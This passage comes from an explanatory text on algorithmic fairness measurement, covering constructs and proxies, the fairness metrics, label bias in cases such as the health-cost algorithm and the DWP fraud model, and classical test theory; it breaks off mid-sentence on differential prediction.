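# Measuring unobservable target variables in algorithmic fairness analysis

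## Constructs, proxies and fairness metrics

Algorithmic fairness analysis compares how a predictive model treats different groups, usually by counting its decisions and errors in each group. To count errors, an analyst needs the right answer for each person. That answer is often unavailable because no one can observe the quantity that matters, such as ability, health need or the risk of reoffending. The analyst then counts errors against a recorded stand-in, such as a test score, a medical bill or an arrest. The gap between the stand-in and the real quantity can create a finding of unfairness, hide one or reverse it.

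A college might want to admit the applicants with the most academic ability, but its admissions office cannot observe ability. It has applicants' test scores and school grades, and records of the first-year grades that earlier students earned. The office uses a model fitted to those records to predict each applicant's first-year average, then admits applicants from the highest prediction down until it runs out of places.

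In this case, ability is a construct, a quantity of interest that nobody can observe directly. Test scores and grades are proxies, observed variables that the college uses in place of the construct. The forecast average is a prediction, and admission is a decision. In everyday talk about "merit", people confuse all four. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) attributes much of the disagreement among fairness researchers to that kind of confusion. The paper also uses college admissions as its running example, with "grit" as a construct and a score on a self-report survey as its proxy.

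A much better prediction can improve the decisions based on it only slightly. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, studied applications to a US master's program in public policy. Adding scores from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, to their baseline model raised the share of variation in first-semester grades that it explained from 18% to 35%. They then simulated admitting the top fifth of applicants with and without the scores. Using the scores raised the average grade of the admitted class only from 3.58 to 3.63 and changed about 13% of decisions, mostly for applicants near the cutoff. The study covers one program, and the researchers had to estimate grades for everyone who did not enroll. Both results also concern grades, which are not a measurement of ability.

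### Notation

Five symbols cover most of what follows.

- Y* is the true outcome, the value of the construct that the analyst wants to predict and does not observe. Here Y* = 1 if an applicant has the ability to do well at the college, and 0 otherwise.
- Y is the proxy label, the recorded outcome that stands in for Y*. Here Y = 1 if the student's first-year average is a B or better.
- X stands for the features, the model's inputs: test scores and school grades.
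- A is the group between which the analyst compares results, for example students from poorer and from richer families.
- Ŷ is the model's prediction. For a yes-or-no prediction, Ŷ = 1 means that the model predicts success.

Test scores and first-year grades are both proxies for ability. The scores are part of X, the model's inputs, while first-year grades are the target variable, which the statistician trains the model to predict.

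It is easy to confuse a measured outcome (Y) with the construct it stands for (Y*). Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, compared students of similar background at several highly selective US colleges. Students with a perfect score on the SAT, the main US college admissions test, earned first-year averages 0.43 points higher on a four-point scale than students who scored 1200. Students with a high school average of 4.0 differed from those with 3.2 by less than 0.1 points. These figures relate test scores and high school grades (X) to first-year college grades (Y). The researchers also read them as evidence about academic preparation (Y*), which assumes that first-year grades reflect preparation equally well for all students. If some students earn lower grades because they work night shifts, the figures are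 still correct but are weaker evidence about preparation.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, make the hidden assumption explicit by splitting the work into two steps. In the measurement step, developers adopt a measurement model, a statistical statement of how the construct gives rise to the observed variables. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict the output of the first step. Developers can test the prediction step on held-out data, but they cannot test the measurement step this way because the data do not contain Y*. They also cannot avoid the measurement step. The common practice, according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026), is to pick one reasonable proxy and treat it as if it were Y*. This still adopts a measurement model, Y = Y*, which is a very strong assumption.

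### Some constructs and their proxies

Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature result directly from mismatches between a construct and the way someone chose to measure it. The table lists constructs and their proxies from several fields, along with one other factor that can change each proxy while the construct stays the same.

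| Field | Construct | Proxy | What else can move the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Intelligence | IQ score | Practice with similar tests |
| Schools | Teacher effectiveness | Change in pupils' test scores | Pupils' lives outside school |
| Criminal justice | Offending | Arrest | Police decisions about whom to arrest |
| Medicine | Health need | Medical cost | Access to care |
| Sociology | Socioeconomic status | Income | Stage of life: rich students earn little |
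| Employment | Job performance | Supervisor's review | The supervisor's standards |
| Content moderation | Toxicity of a comment | Annotators' ratings | Who the annotators are |

The ratings in the last row are measurements like the others, even though a person has judged the property of interest itself. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each human label as the result of both that property and the circumstances of the person who judged it.

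### The fairness metrics, from one table of counts

A fairness metric is a statistic of predictions or errors that an analyst compares between groups. To calculate the common ones, suppose that for one year the college admits all 200 applicants, stores the model's predictions unread and waits for the first-year grades. The counts are invented.

| Prediction and outcome | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
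| True positives (Ŷ = 1, Y = 1) | 48 | 24 |
| False positives (Ŷ = 1, Y = 0) | 8 | 14 |
| False negatives (Ŷ = 0, Y = 1) | 12 | 6 |
| True negatives (Ŷ = 0, Y = 0) | 32 | 56 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

These counts give four rates with standard definitions, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) sets out in a single notation.

The selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1), is the share of a group that the college would admit if it followed the model. It is 56/100 = 0.56 in group 1 and 38/100 = 0.38 in group 2. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, so this model fails it.

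The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of successful students whom the model had marked as successes. It is 48/60 = 0.80 in group 1 and 24/30 = 0.80 in group 2. The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of unsuccessful students whom the model had marked as successes. It is 8/40 = 0.20 in group 1 and 14/70 = 0.20 in group 2. Equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups, as they do here.

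The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), conditions on the prediction instead of the outcome. It is the share of students predicted to succeed who did succeed, which is 48/56 = 0.86 in group 1 and 24/38 = 0.63 in group 2. Predictive parity requires these values to be equal, so the model violates it by a wide margin.

So the same model, with the same 200 students, passes one test and fails two. This is no quirk of the numbers. Write p for the base rate, the share of a group with Y = 1, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

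PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

The base rate p is 0.6 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, this difference in p makes PPV differ too, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. Mitchell and colleagues review several theorems of this type. The choice between metrics is a question about values, as Jacobs and Wallach insist, and algebra cannot settle it. Equalised odds suits the applicant, who wants to know whether equally successful people had equal chances, while predictive parity suits the admissions officer, who wants a positive prediction to mean the same thing whoever receives it.

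When the target is unobserved, though, the most important difference between the metrics is whether Y appears in the formula. The selection rate needs only Ŷ and A. The true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value all need an outcome, so each has two versions. For the true positive rate, these are P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1), which software can calculate, and P(Ŷ = 1 | Y* = 1), which the college cares about. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) shows that methods for assessing and enforcing fairness on a proxy do not extend to the true outcome. The 0.80 in both groups therefore describes B averages, and may or may not hold for ability. Even *Common fairness metrics*, a user guide for the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, warns that equalised odds assumes Y is a good measurement.

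Demographic parity only partly avoids the problem of measurement error in Y, though Mitchell and colleagues list such error as one reason to choose it. Because the model is trained on Y, errors in Y can already have shaped Ŷ before anyone calculates a selection rate. Equal rates also don't show who was selected. The Fairlearn guide repeats a textbook example of a company that hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, at the same rate. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the second group looks worse afterwards because the company chose its members badly.

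### Three ways a proxy can fail

Suppose that an applicant's true ability, on the scale of the admissions test, is 600.

The test may contain random error. The applicant scores 580 on a bad day, then 615, then 605, and the average over many sittings approaches 600. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same pattern in measuring a person's height with a ruler. Each reading is the true height plus an error that averages zero, so the average of many readings approaches the true height. Colleges see only one or two scores per applicant, which is too few to average out the error.

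The error may instead differ by group, which statisticians call differential error. Say that applicants from group 2 with a true ability of 600 score 570 on average. Having them sit the test more often would make their average score more precise but leave it 30 points too low. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height on dating websites. An earlier study found that both men and women exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Anyone who treats those errors as random will misestimate the height difference between men and women.

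Differential error need not be a shift in the average. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, write each score or grade as true ability plus an error whose mean and variance both depend on the group. In the notation used here,

X = Y* + ε, with ε ~ N(μ_A, σ²_A),

where Y* is now a point on a scale instead of a yes or no. A college that knows μ for each group can subtract it and remove the shift completely. It cannot remove a difference in σ². For the group with noisier scores it has less to go on, so its best estimates stay closer to the average and fewer applicants stand out. Garg and colleagues prove that a college with places for fewer than half its applicants will then under-admit the noisier group, even if ability has exactly the same distribution in both. Their college is an idealised one that knows every error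 distribution and may use group membership. Real colleges have less to work with. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, as Gaebler and colleagues note, US colleges generally cannot lawfully consider an applicant's race, which puts even the simple subtraction out of reach for racial groups.

Finally, the proxy may measure something other than the intended construct. If scores on a test depend mostly on reading speed, they could be perfectly repeatable and equally accurate in every group, but still only as measures of reading speed. Income has this defect as a proxy for socioeconomic status. An artist with family wealth and small earnings has a low income, correctly recorded, but a high status. Measuring the proxy more accurately does not fix this problem.

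Real proxies usually fail in more than one of these ways, and one failure can produce another. First-year grades depend partly on exam luck and partly on how many hours a student has free to study, which is separate from ability. If one group has less free time, grades will understate that group's ability, so measuring the wrong thing also produces differential error. The result is label bias, a systematic difference between Y and Y*.

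### Unobservable and unrecorded outcomes

Gaebler and colleagues had 13,092 applications, but first-semester grades only for the 2,159 applicants who enrolled. Ability was unobserved for all 13,092. A rejected applicant's grades are missing because of the admissions decision, and a different decision would have produced them, whereas ability would have been unobservable whatever the college did.

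These problems have different remedies. Unrecorded grades require more data or an assumption about the people who are missing. Gaebler and colleagues filled the gaps statistically, which works if enrolled and unenrolled applicants with similar files would have earned similar grades. The imaginary college above admitted everyone, so it had Y for every applicant but still had no values of Y*. To get from Y to Y*, it would need a measurement model, however many students it admitted. Medical costs are an intermediate case. Boeschoten and colleagues point out that a patient's true costs are measurable in principle, but the records always contain some error. An analyst can treat such a quantity as unobserved too, and a careful audit of the records could show how large the error is.

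### The order of the work

An analyst has to establish what the target variable Y measures before auditing, because a true positive rate has no clear meaning otherwise.

1. Choose the target variable, and with it the proxy label.
2. Model the error in a single score.
3. Where several proxies exist, combine them into an estimate of the construct.
4. Check whether the resulting measure captures what the analyst intended, which is the question of validity.
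5. Compute fairness metrics against the proxy label, and work out how far errors in the label could move them.
6. Account for outcomes that past decisions hid or changed.
7. State the assumptions about group differences that no data can settle.
8. Decide what to change in the model, the labels or the data, and what the evidence permits anyone to conclude about fairness.

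## Choosing the target variable

A bank that wants to lend to creditworthy people has records of missed payments but not of creditworthiness itself. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses this example to describe choosing a target as translating a goal into data. The bank has to decide which event to predict, how many missed months amount to a default, how long to follow each loan, and which past borrowers to include. The result is the target variable Y, a column with a 1 or a 0 for each borrower.

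The choice of target variable affects fairness before anyone trains a model. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff and decides to predict sales figures. High sales may be more common in one group than in another. The employer may also record performance less accurately for some groups, or the available features may predict it less well for them. Changing the target can therefore create or remove a disparity, even if the algorithm stays the same.

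### How a car-finance company defined a good lead

Passi and Barocas also studied how a company made such a choice. One of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted to finance a car but had poor or short credit histories. It sold these "leads" to car dealers, and wanted to improve them so that dealers would keep buying.

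Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer would finance the person. Because dealers apply different rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists could not train a matching model without those decisions.

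They turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily with dealers. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that different suppliers drew differently. The business analysts then pointed out that approval was much more likely above a score of 500, which reduced the task to a yes-or-no prediction. By this stage the target stood at the end of a chain of proxies:

lead quality → chance of finance → dealer's decision → credit score → score above 500

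Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cutoff, and the models did little better than chance on them. Free tax data did not help. Commercial data might have helped, but the data scientist could not tell without buying them. The company halted the project two months later.

The two versions of the target would have treated borrowers differently. A matching model gives most people some chance of reaching a dealer, but it repeats the preferences in dealers' past decisions, including any prejudices. With the cutoff, dealers might meet customers unlike those they had financed before, but people scoring below 500 might never reach a dealer. Passi and Barocas do not say which is fairer, since that depends on whether one cares more about access to credit or about changing dealers' habits. The team never debated this question and chose the target based on the available data, their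 cost and the accuracy of the models.

### Five criteria and five strategies

CarCorp was one company, though the researchers saw similar dynamics in its parent's other projects. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about targets they had built. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand. The interviewees typically started from the data they had, tried a target, looked at the result and adjusted it. They judged a target by five criteria:

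- Validity: does it capture the intended construct?
- Predictability: can a model predict it accurately enough?
- Simplicity: can colleagues understand and maintain it?
- Portability: does the definition still work in another school, hospital or region?
- Resource requirements: what does it cost in money, time and data?

The criteria often conflict. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool rejected a model with several targets, which might have been more valid, because its code was too fragile to use in schools across the country. A data scientist at a maths tutoring company could have checked the company's models better with more test scores, but did not want pupils to lose more class time to tests.

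In these conflicts, the interviewees were often more willing to compromise on validity, which has no single numerical score, than on predictive accuracy. One interviewee decided whether to continue a project by whether the model reached 0.7 on AUC, an accuracy measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Favoring accuracy over validity is worrying, since a proxy may be easy to predict precisely because it measures something other than the construct.

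When a target failed one of the criteria, the data scientists used five strategies to repair it.

| Strategy | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reusing a target from earlier projects | Predicting whether a student's college average will exceed 3.0, because other admissions models did |
| Composing | Combining several outcomes | Defining "academic work ethic" from school grades and test scores together |
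| Swapping | Replacing one outcome with another | Predicting kidney disease instead of heart disease as a complication of diabetes, because heart disease was hard to predict |
| Bridging | Predicting a cheap outcome and checking it against a better, scarcer one | Using a pupil's first online lesson to estimate reading ability, then comparing the estimates with the few test scores available |
| Refining | Adjusting a definition in small steps | Revising the rules that label an animal as diseased, with a vet's help, 20 to 30 times |

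The work-ethic measure shows how much a composed target can assume. If G is a student's grade average and Ĝ(T) is the average that a regression predicts from the student's test scores T, then

work ethic = G − Ĝ(T).

A student whose grades are lower than predicted gets a negative score. Some evidence supported reading a low score as laziness. Students with low scores were more willing to copy homework, and the scores matched later dropout and graduation. But a student who looks after a sick parent in the evenings can have the same negative score, and a model trained on these scores would treat that student as lazy.

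Swapping the target variable can make prediction too easy. The features in the diabetes project included biomarkers closely related to the definition of kidney disease, so the model may have predicted the new target well without learning much. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but said that a model for clinical use would need a stricter standard.

Sometimes no strategy for choosing a target variable works. One interviewee was building a model to find patients in a general clinic who were at risk of coeliac disease. The model predicted test results well, but only patients who already looked ill to their doctors had been tested, and the clinic wanted to screen everybody. The accuracy figures did not reveal this problem. The team found no way round it and abandoned the project. The study interviewed fifteen people from the researchers' own professional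 networks, so it cannot show how often teams miss such a problem, but it does show that the problem is easy to miss.

### Health costs and health need

The best-known study of a badly chosen target examined an algorithm already in wide use. Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one algorithm's scores, its inputs and data on the patients' later health.

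The programs aim to help the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, and the developer assumed that patients with greater need would have higher medical costs. The algorithm therefore used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

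The algorithm looked fair when measured by cost but not when measured by illness. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, average spending was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

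Both findings can hold because equal illness did not lead to equal spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. With health need as Y* and cost as Y, this is label bias:

E[Y | Y* = y, Black] < E[Y | Y* = y, white].

A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same expected cost, and a model that predicted cost perfectly would still have ranked the Black patient too low. All the patients had insurance, so being uninsured does not explain the gap. The researchers cite earlier work on possible causes, including transport, inflexible jobs, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' treatment of Black patients, but do not measure how much each contributes.

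The study's measure of illness is itself a proxy. A condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). If more of their illness went undiagnosed as a result, the real gap in need was larger than the study reports.

To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could select patients this way, because the simulation used illness counts from the year the algorithm was predicting. The simulation shows the size of the problem but does not forecast what a better model would achieve.

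The researchers trained three new models with the same method on different targets, again without using race, and tested them on patients held out from training. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
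| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group's share of all spending fell by about a quarter, but its share of chronic conditions rose by 41%.

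Human review did little to correct the original scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, a difference that chance could easily explain. Enrolling the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have produced a group that was 29.2% Black.

There were reasons to choose cost as the target. The programs exist partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it also judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But the programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care, so avoidable cost would have been a better target even for a hospital that cared only about its budget.

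The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the finding. At equal risk scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build this target into a later release. The 84% reduction is a result from development and is not evidence of what hospitals use today.

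The case has changed what reviewers ask. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) cites it and includes a check of whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Insurers still use algorithms heavily. One quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) reported using them in almost every part of its business, including care management, though the quotation does not specify which targets they predict.

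*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity evaluation as a measure of health need. This is plausible if the evaluation pools all patients, because sicker people cost more on average. Checking each racial group separately would have exposed the problem, since that is how Obermeyer and colleagues found it.

### Inaccurate claims and fraud

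The hospital had other information about health, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) cannot observe a claimant's intention. New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. The DWP uses a machine learning model to pick out requests with a high risk of fraud, and a caseworker then approves or refuses each one.

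According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, DWP used inaccuracy as its proxy for fraud, so honest mistakes, such as misremembering the date of a house move, counted as positive cases. Other sources describe the label slightly differently. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the caseworker refuses payment. A DWP technical record with the same title describes the target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data". UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which covers a report by the government's auditor, mentions training on past fraud referrals and a model that flags "fraud and error" together. None of these outcomes establishes that a claimant intended to deceive. A caseworker might, for instance, refuse an honest claimant who cannot produce a document.

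The 2025 assessment compares groups on two ratios. For age, the comparison group is claimants aged 35 to 44, and for nationality it is UK nationals.

| Group | Rate of referral, relative to comparison group | Rate of refusal after referral, relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

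The last column compares positive predictive values, with refusal as Y. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were nearly three times as likely to be referred, yet caseworkers refused a much smaller share of those referred. DWP concluded that the model was working less well than expected for some groups. It decided to retrain the model but keep using it, and judged the concerns about discrimination to be minimal.

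Caseworkers refused referred requests from non-UK nationals about as often as those from UK nationals but, as with the hospital's equal costs, the similar rates may hide a difference between the groups. If non-UK nationals find it harder to supply the evidence that a caseworker wants, more of their refused requests will be honest, and their rate of fraud will be lower despite the similar refusal rates. Data on the reasons for refusal would be needed to tell whether this happens. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and took no further action.

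DWP hides the risk score from caseworkers, does not tell them when the model made the referral, and mixes in randomly chosen low-risk requests. These precautions discourage caseworkers from deferring to the model, but a refusal still does not prove fraud. If DWP retrains the model on the same outcomes, the label will still record refusals rather than proven fraud.

In a written answer, a minister has since stated that DWP does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and described separate reviews of claims "at risk of being incorrect" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported a trial of a model that selects claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. If this model predicts incorrect claims and DWP uses it only to correct them, its label suits its purpose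 much better. An organisation can narrow the gap between Y and Y* by changing Y*, as long as nobody later treats a high score as a sign of dishonesty.

### When several targets are defensible

Sometimes there is no single best target. Avoidable costs and chronic conditions were both reasonable targets for the hospital, but the choice between them changed which patients were selected. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) measure how much such a choice matters when places are limited.

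Suppose a program has two places for five patients. One model predicts cost and another predicts chronic conditions. The invented scores below are in standard deviations above the average for all the hospital's patients.

| Patient | Cost | Conditions | 60% cost, 40% conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| Ben | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Carla | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.96 |
| Dev | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
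| Ewa | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

Ana and Ben get the places if the target is cost, and Carla and Ana get them if it is conditions. Ana and Dev get them if the target is a mixture of the two, although Dev would not get a place under either target alone.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues call such a mixture an index model. With K targets, its score is

ŷ(x; α) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + … + α_K ŷ_K(x),

where each ŷ_k is a prediction of one target on a common scale, and the weights α are non-negative and sum to 1. An alternative is to combine the recorded outcomes first and train one model on the result, which they call an index variable. With linear regression, the two methods give the same predictions.

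Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people whose selection depends on the weights. In the example it is 3/5, because Ben, Carla and Dev are selected under some weights but not others. Ana is selected under all weights and Ewa under none, so they are "stable points". The hospital can justify its decisions about these two without defending its choice of weights, but for the other three it has to explain that choice. The same method can find the largest and smallest number of people from a group who could be selected as the weights vary.

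Watson-Daniels and colleagues applied this to the synthetic version of the hospital's records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They found that the choice of target could matter considerably more than the choice between almost equally accurate models of the same target. An analyst who compares many algorithms for only one target may therefore miss the more important decision.

One response is to combine targets, which worked well in the manufacturer's experiment, but somebody still has to choose the weights. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, a US tool that helps decide who gets housing services, adds up the predicted chances of a mental health hospitalisation, a jail booking and at least four emergency room visits within a year. A simple sum treats a jail booking and a hospitalisation as equally good reasons for housing someone. It also gives a low score to a homeless person who avoids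 both hospitals and the police. Being a stable point would not help that person, because a decision can be the same for every target when all the targets share a flaw. A measurement model, which estimates latent health need from several indicators, gives a more principled way to set weights but still needs assumptions about the indicators' errors.

An organisation can also decline to predict. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* argues that when a model fails a validity test, developers should reconsider whether the task suits prediction. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that a low share of stable selections could be a reason not to adopt a model. But a program with too few places still has to choose people by doctors' judgement, a waiting list or a lottery, and each method has its own errors. Declining to predict can also mean losing a benefit. DWP reports that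 its model finds fraudulent advances at 2.9 times the rate of a randomly drawn comparison sample, though caseworkers' decisions define "fraudulent" in this figure too.

### Planned measurement or making do

Social scientists traditionally plan a measurement before they collect data. To measure proficiency in mathematics, for example, they define it, design a test and then give the test to pupils. This lets them deal with foreseeable errors early, such as by writing questions that do not depend on reading speed and by testing a whole population instead of only the people who come forward. An analyst who inherits billing records cannot choose what was recorded or who was included.

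One argument for making do is that it saves money and demands less time and patience from the people measured. Working with real data also exposes problems that a plan would miss. The essay-scoring team began with the standard accuracy measure in its field, but the model that did best on it almost never gave the top mark, and some students rewrote an essay dozens of times to get one. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that researchers should build tools to make this improvised work more rigorous rather than try to replace it with top-down planning.

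The health-cost case mostly supports them. The hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results, so finding a better target only required comparing the candidates within each racial group. The fraud case is harder because past refusals don't show what claimants intended. DWP would need new data, but perhaps not very much. It already sends a random sample of requests to caseworkers. If they recorded the reason for each refusal, and investigators established intent in some of those cases, DWP could use this small, carefully planned set of labels to check the convenient label it has for many more requests. This is the bridging strategy, and for high-stakes decisions it is probably better than relying on either approach alone.

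## Modelling the error in a single test score

After choosing a proxy, an analyst has to decide how far to trust a single value of it. For a test score, the simplest measurement model is classical test theory, which psychologists developed in the early twentieth century. It splits the observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E.

T is the true score, the average that a person would reach over an endless series of independent sittings. E is the error on the day. Each person's errors average zero, and across people they are unrelated to T. The two variances therefore add up, and the reliability of the test is the share that comes from true scores:

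ρ = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)).

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 100 and a reliability of ρ = 0.9. True scores then contribute 9,000 of the total variance of 10,000 and error contributes 1,000, so a typical error is √1,000, or about 32 points. Researchers can estimate ρ without observing the true score T, because if the same people sit two equivalent versions of the test, the correlation between their two scores equals ρ.

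A true score, T, is not the same as ability, because it includes advantages such as reading speed that recur at every sitting. Most of the calculations below set T equal to ability, Y*, which overstates the test's accuracy but shows how much trouble random error can cause by itself.

### Kelley's estimate

An applicant scores 600 on a test with an average of 500. More people have a true score of 580 than of 620, so a score of 600 more often comes from an applicant at 580 who had good luck than from one at 620 who had bad luck. The best estimate of this applicant's true score is therefore a little below 600.

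The psychologist Truman Kelley gave the formula. A straight line that predicts T from X has the slope Cov(T, X)/Var(X). Because E is unrelated to T, Cov(T, X) is just Var(T), and the slope is ρ. The line must also pass through the average μ, so

T̂ = ρX + (1 − ρ)μ.

The estimate equals the score itself if the test is perfectly reliable, and the average if the test is useless. School districts apply the same idea to teachers. Jacobs and Wallach describe EVAAS, a commercial model that estimates teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores. According to its documentation, each teacher is "assumed to be the state or district average" until there is enough evidence to move the estimate.

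The difficulty is which average to use. Suppose that group 1 averages 500 and group 2 averages 450, and that ρ is 0.9 in both. For an applicant who scores 600, the estimates are

- group 1: 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 500 = 590
- group 2: 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 450 = 585.

Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, use the average score of all examinees in the formula instead. If the groups are of equal size, that average is 475, the reliability in the combined population is about 0.906, and both applicants get 588.

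### Equal scores, unequal estimates

The group version is more accurate on average, though it is open to the objection that when two people give the same performance, one loses five points because of how other people scored. Among everyone who scores 600, members of group 1 have an average true score of 590 and members of group 2 have an average of 585. A college that gives them all 588 underrates the first group and overrates the second on average.

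But an objector could compare applicants of equal ability instead of equal score. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a true score of 600. Over many sittings, each applicant's raw scores would average 600, but their Kelley estimates would average 590 for the applicant from group 1 and 585 for the applicant from group 2, both too low. Brennan (2022), in *Regressed Score Estimates*, warns that such estimates conflict with some traditional assumptions of classical test theory. One of those assumptions is that a person's errors average zero, which is not true of the Kelley estimates in this example.

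Both sides have their arithmetic right, but the defender compares people with the same score and the objector compares people with the same ability. Their disagreement is much the same as the one between predictive parity and equalised odds, and it persists as long as ρ is below 1 and the averages differ.

Using group averages has two further problems in practice. Kelley's formula does not determine which group's average to use. An applicant could be grouped by school, county, sex or family income, and each average would give a different estimate. The formula also does not correct for bias in the group's average. If the test understates the ability of everyone in group 2 by 30 points, the right estimate for the applicant who scored 600 is 615, but the formula gives 585. For race, US law already largely prohibits colleges from using group averages in this way.

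Averaging the scores from two equivalent sittings raises the reliability from 0.9 to about 0.95, which narrows the gap between the two estimates from 5 points to 2.6.

### Why a single prediction line overpredicts

Colleges usually care about true scores because they expect them to predict grades. Suppose that a student's first-year average Y depends on ability in the same way in both groups:

Y = a + bT + u,

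where u is everything else that affects grades, and is unrelated to the score and the group. The college sees only X, so it has to replace T with its best estimate. For group A, the expected grade at a given score is

E[Y | X, A] = a + b(ρX + (1 − ρ)μ_A).

This describes two parallel lines. The line for group 1 is higher by b(1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₂), although the test has no bias and the relationship between ability and grades is the same in both groups. If a college fits a single line to everyone, that line falls between the two and predicts grades that are too high for the lower-scoring group and too low for the other.

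So overprediction is poor evidence that a test favors the group with the lower average, because noise alone will produce it. More important for an audit, noise can also hide a real bias against that group. Suppose the test understates group 2's ability by d points. Group 2's line then rises by bd, since its members are abler than their scores indicate. If d equals (1 − ρ)(μ₁ − μ₂), with both averages taken from observed scores, the two lines coincide. With averages of 500 and 450 and a reliability of 0.9, a test that understated the ability of every member of group 2 by 5 points would look fair in a comparison of predictions.

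### What the admissions data contain

The standard check for this kind of bias goes back to the psychologist Anne Cleary, who compared regression lines for Black and white students in the 1960s. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, set out the modern version. With one predictor, it amounts to fitting
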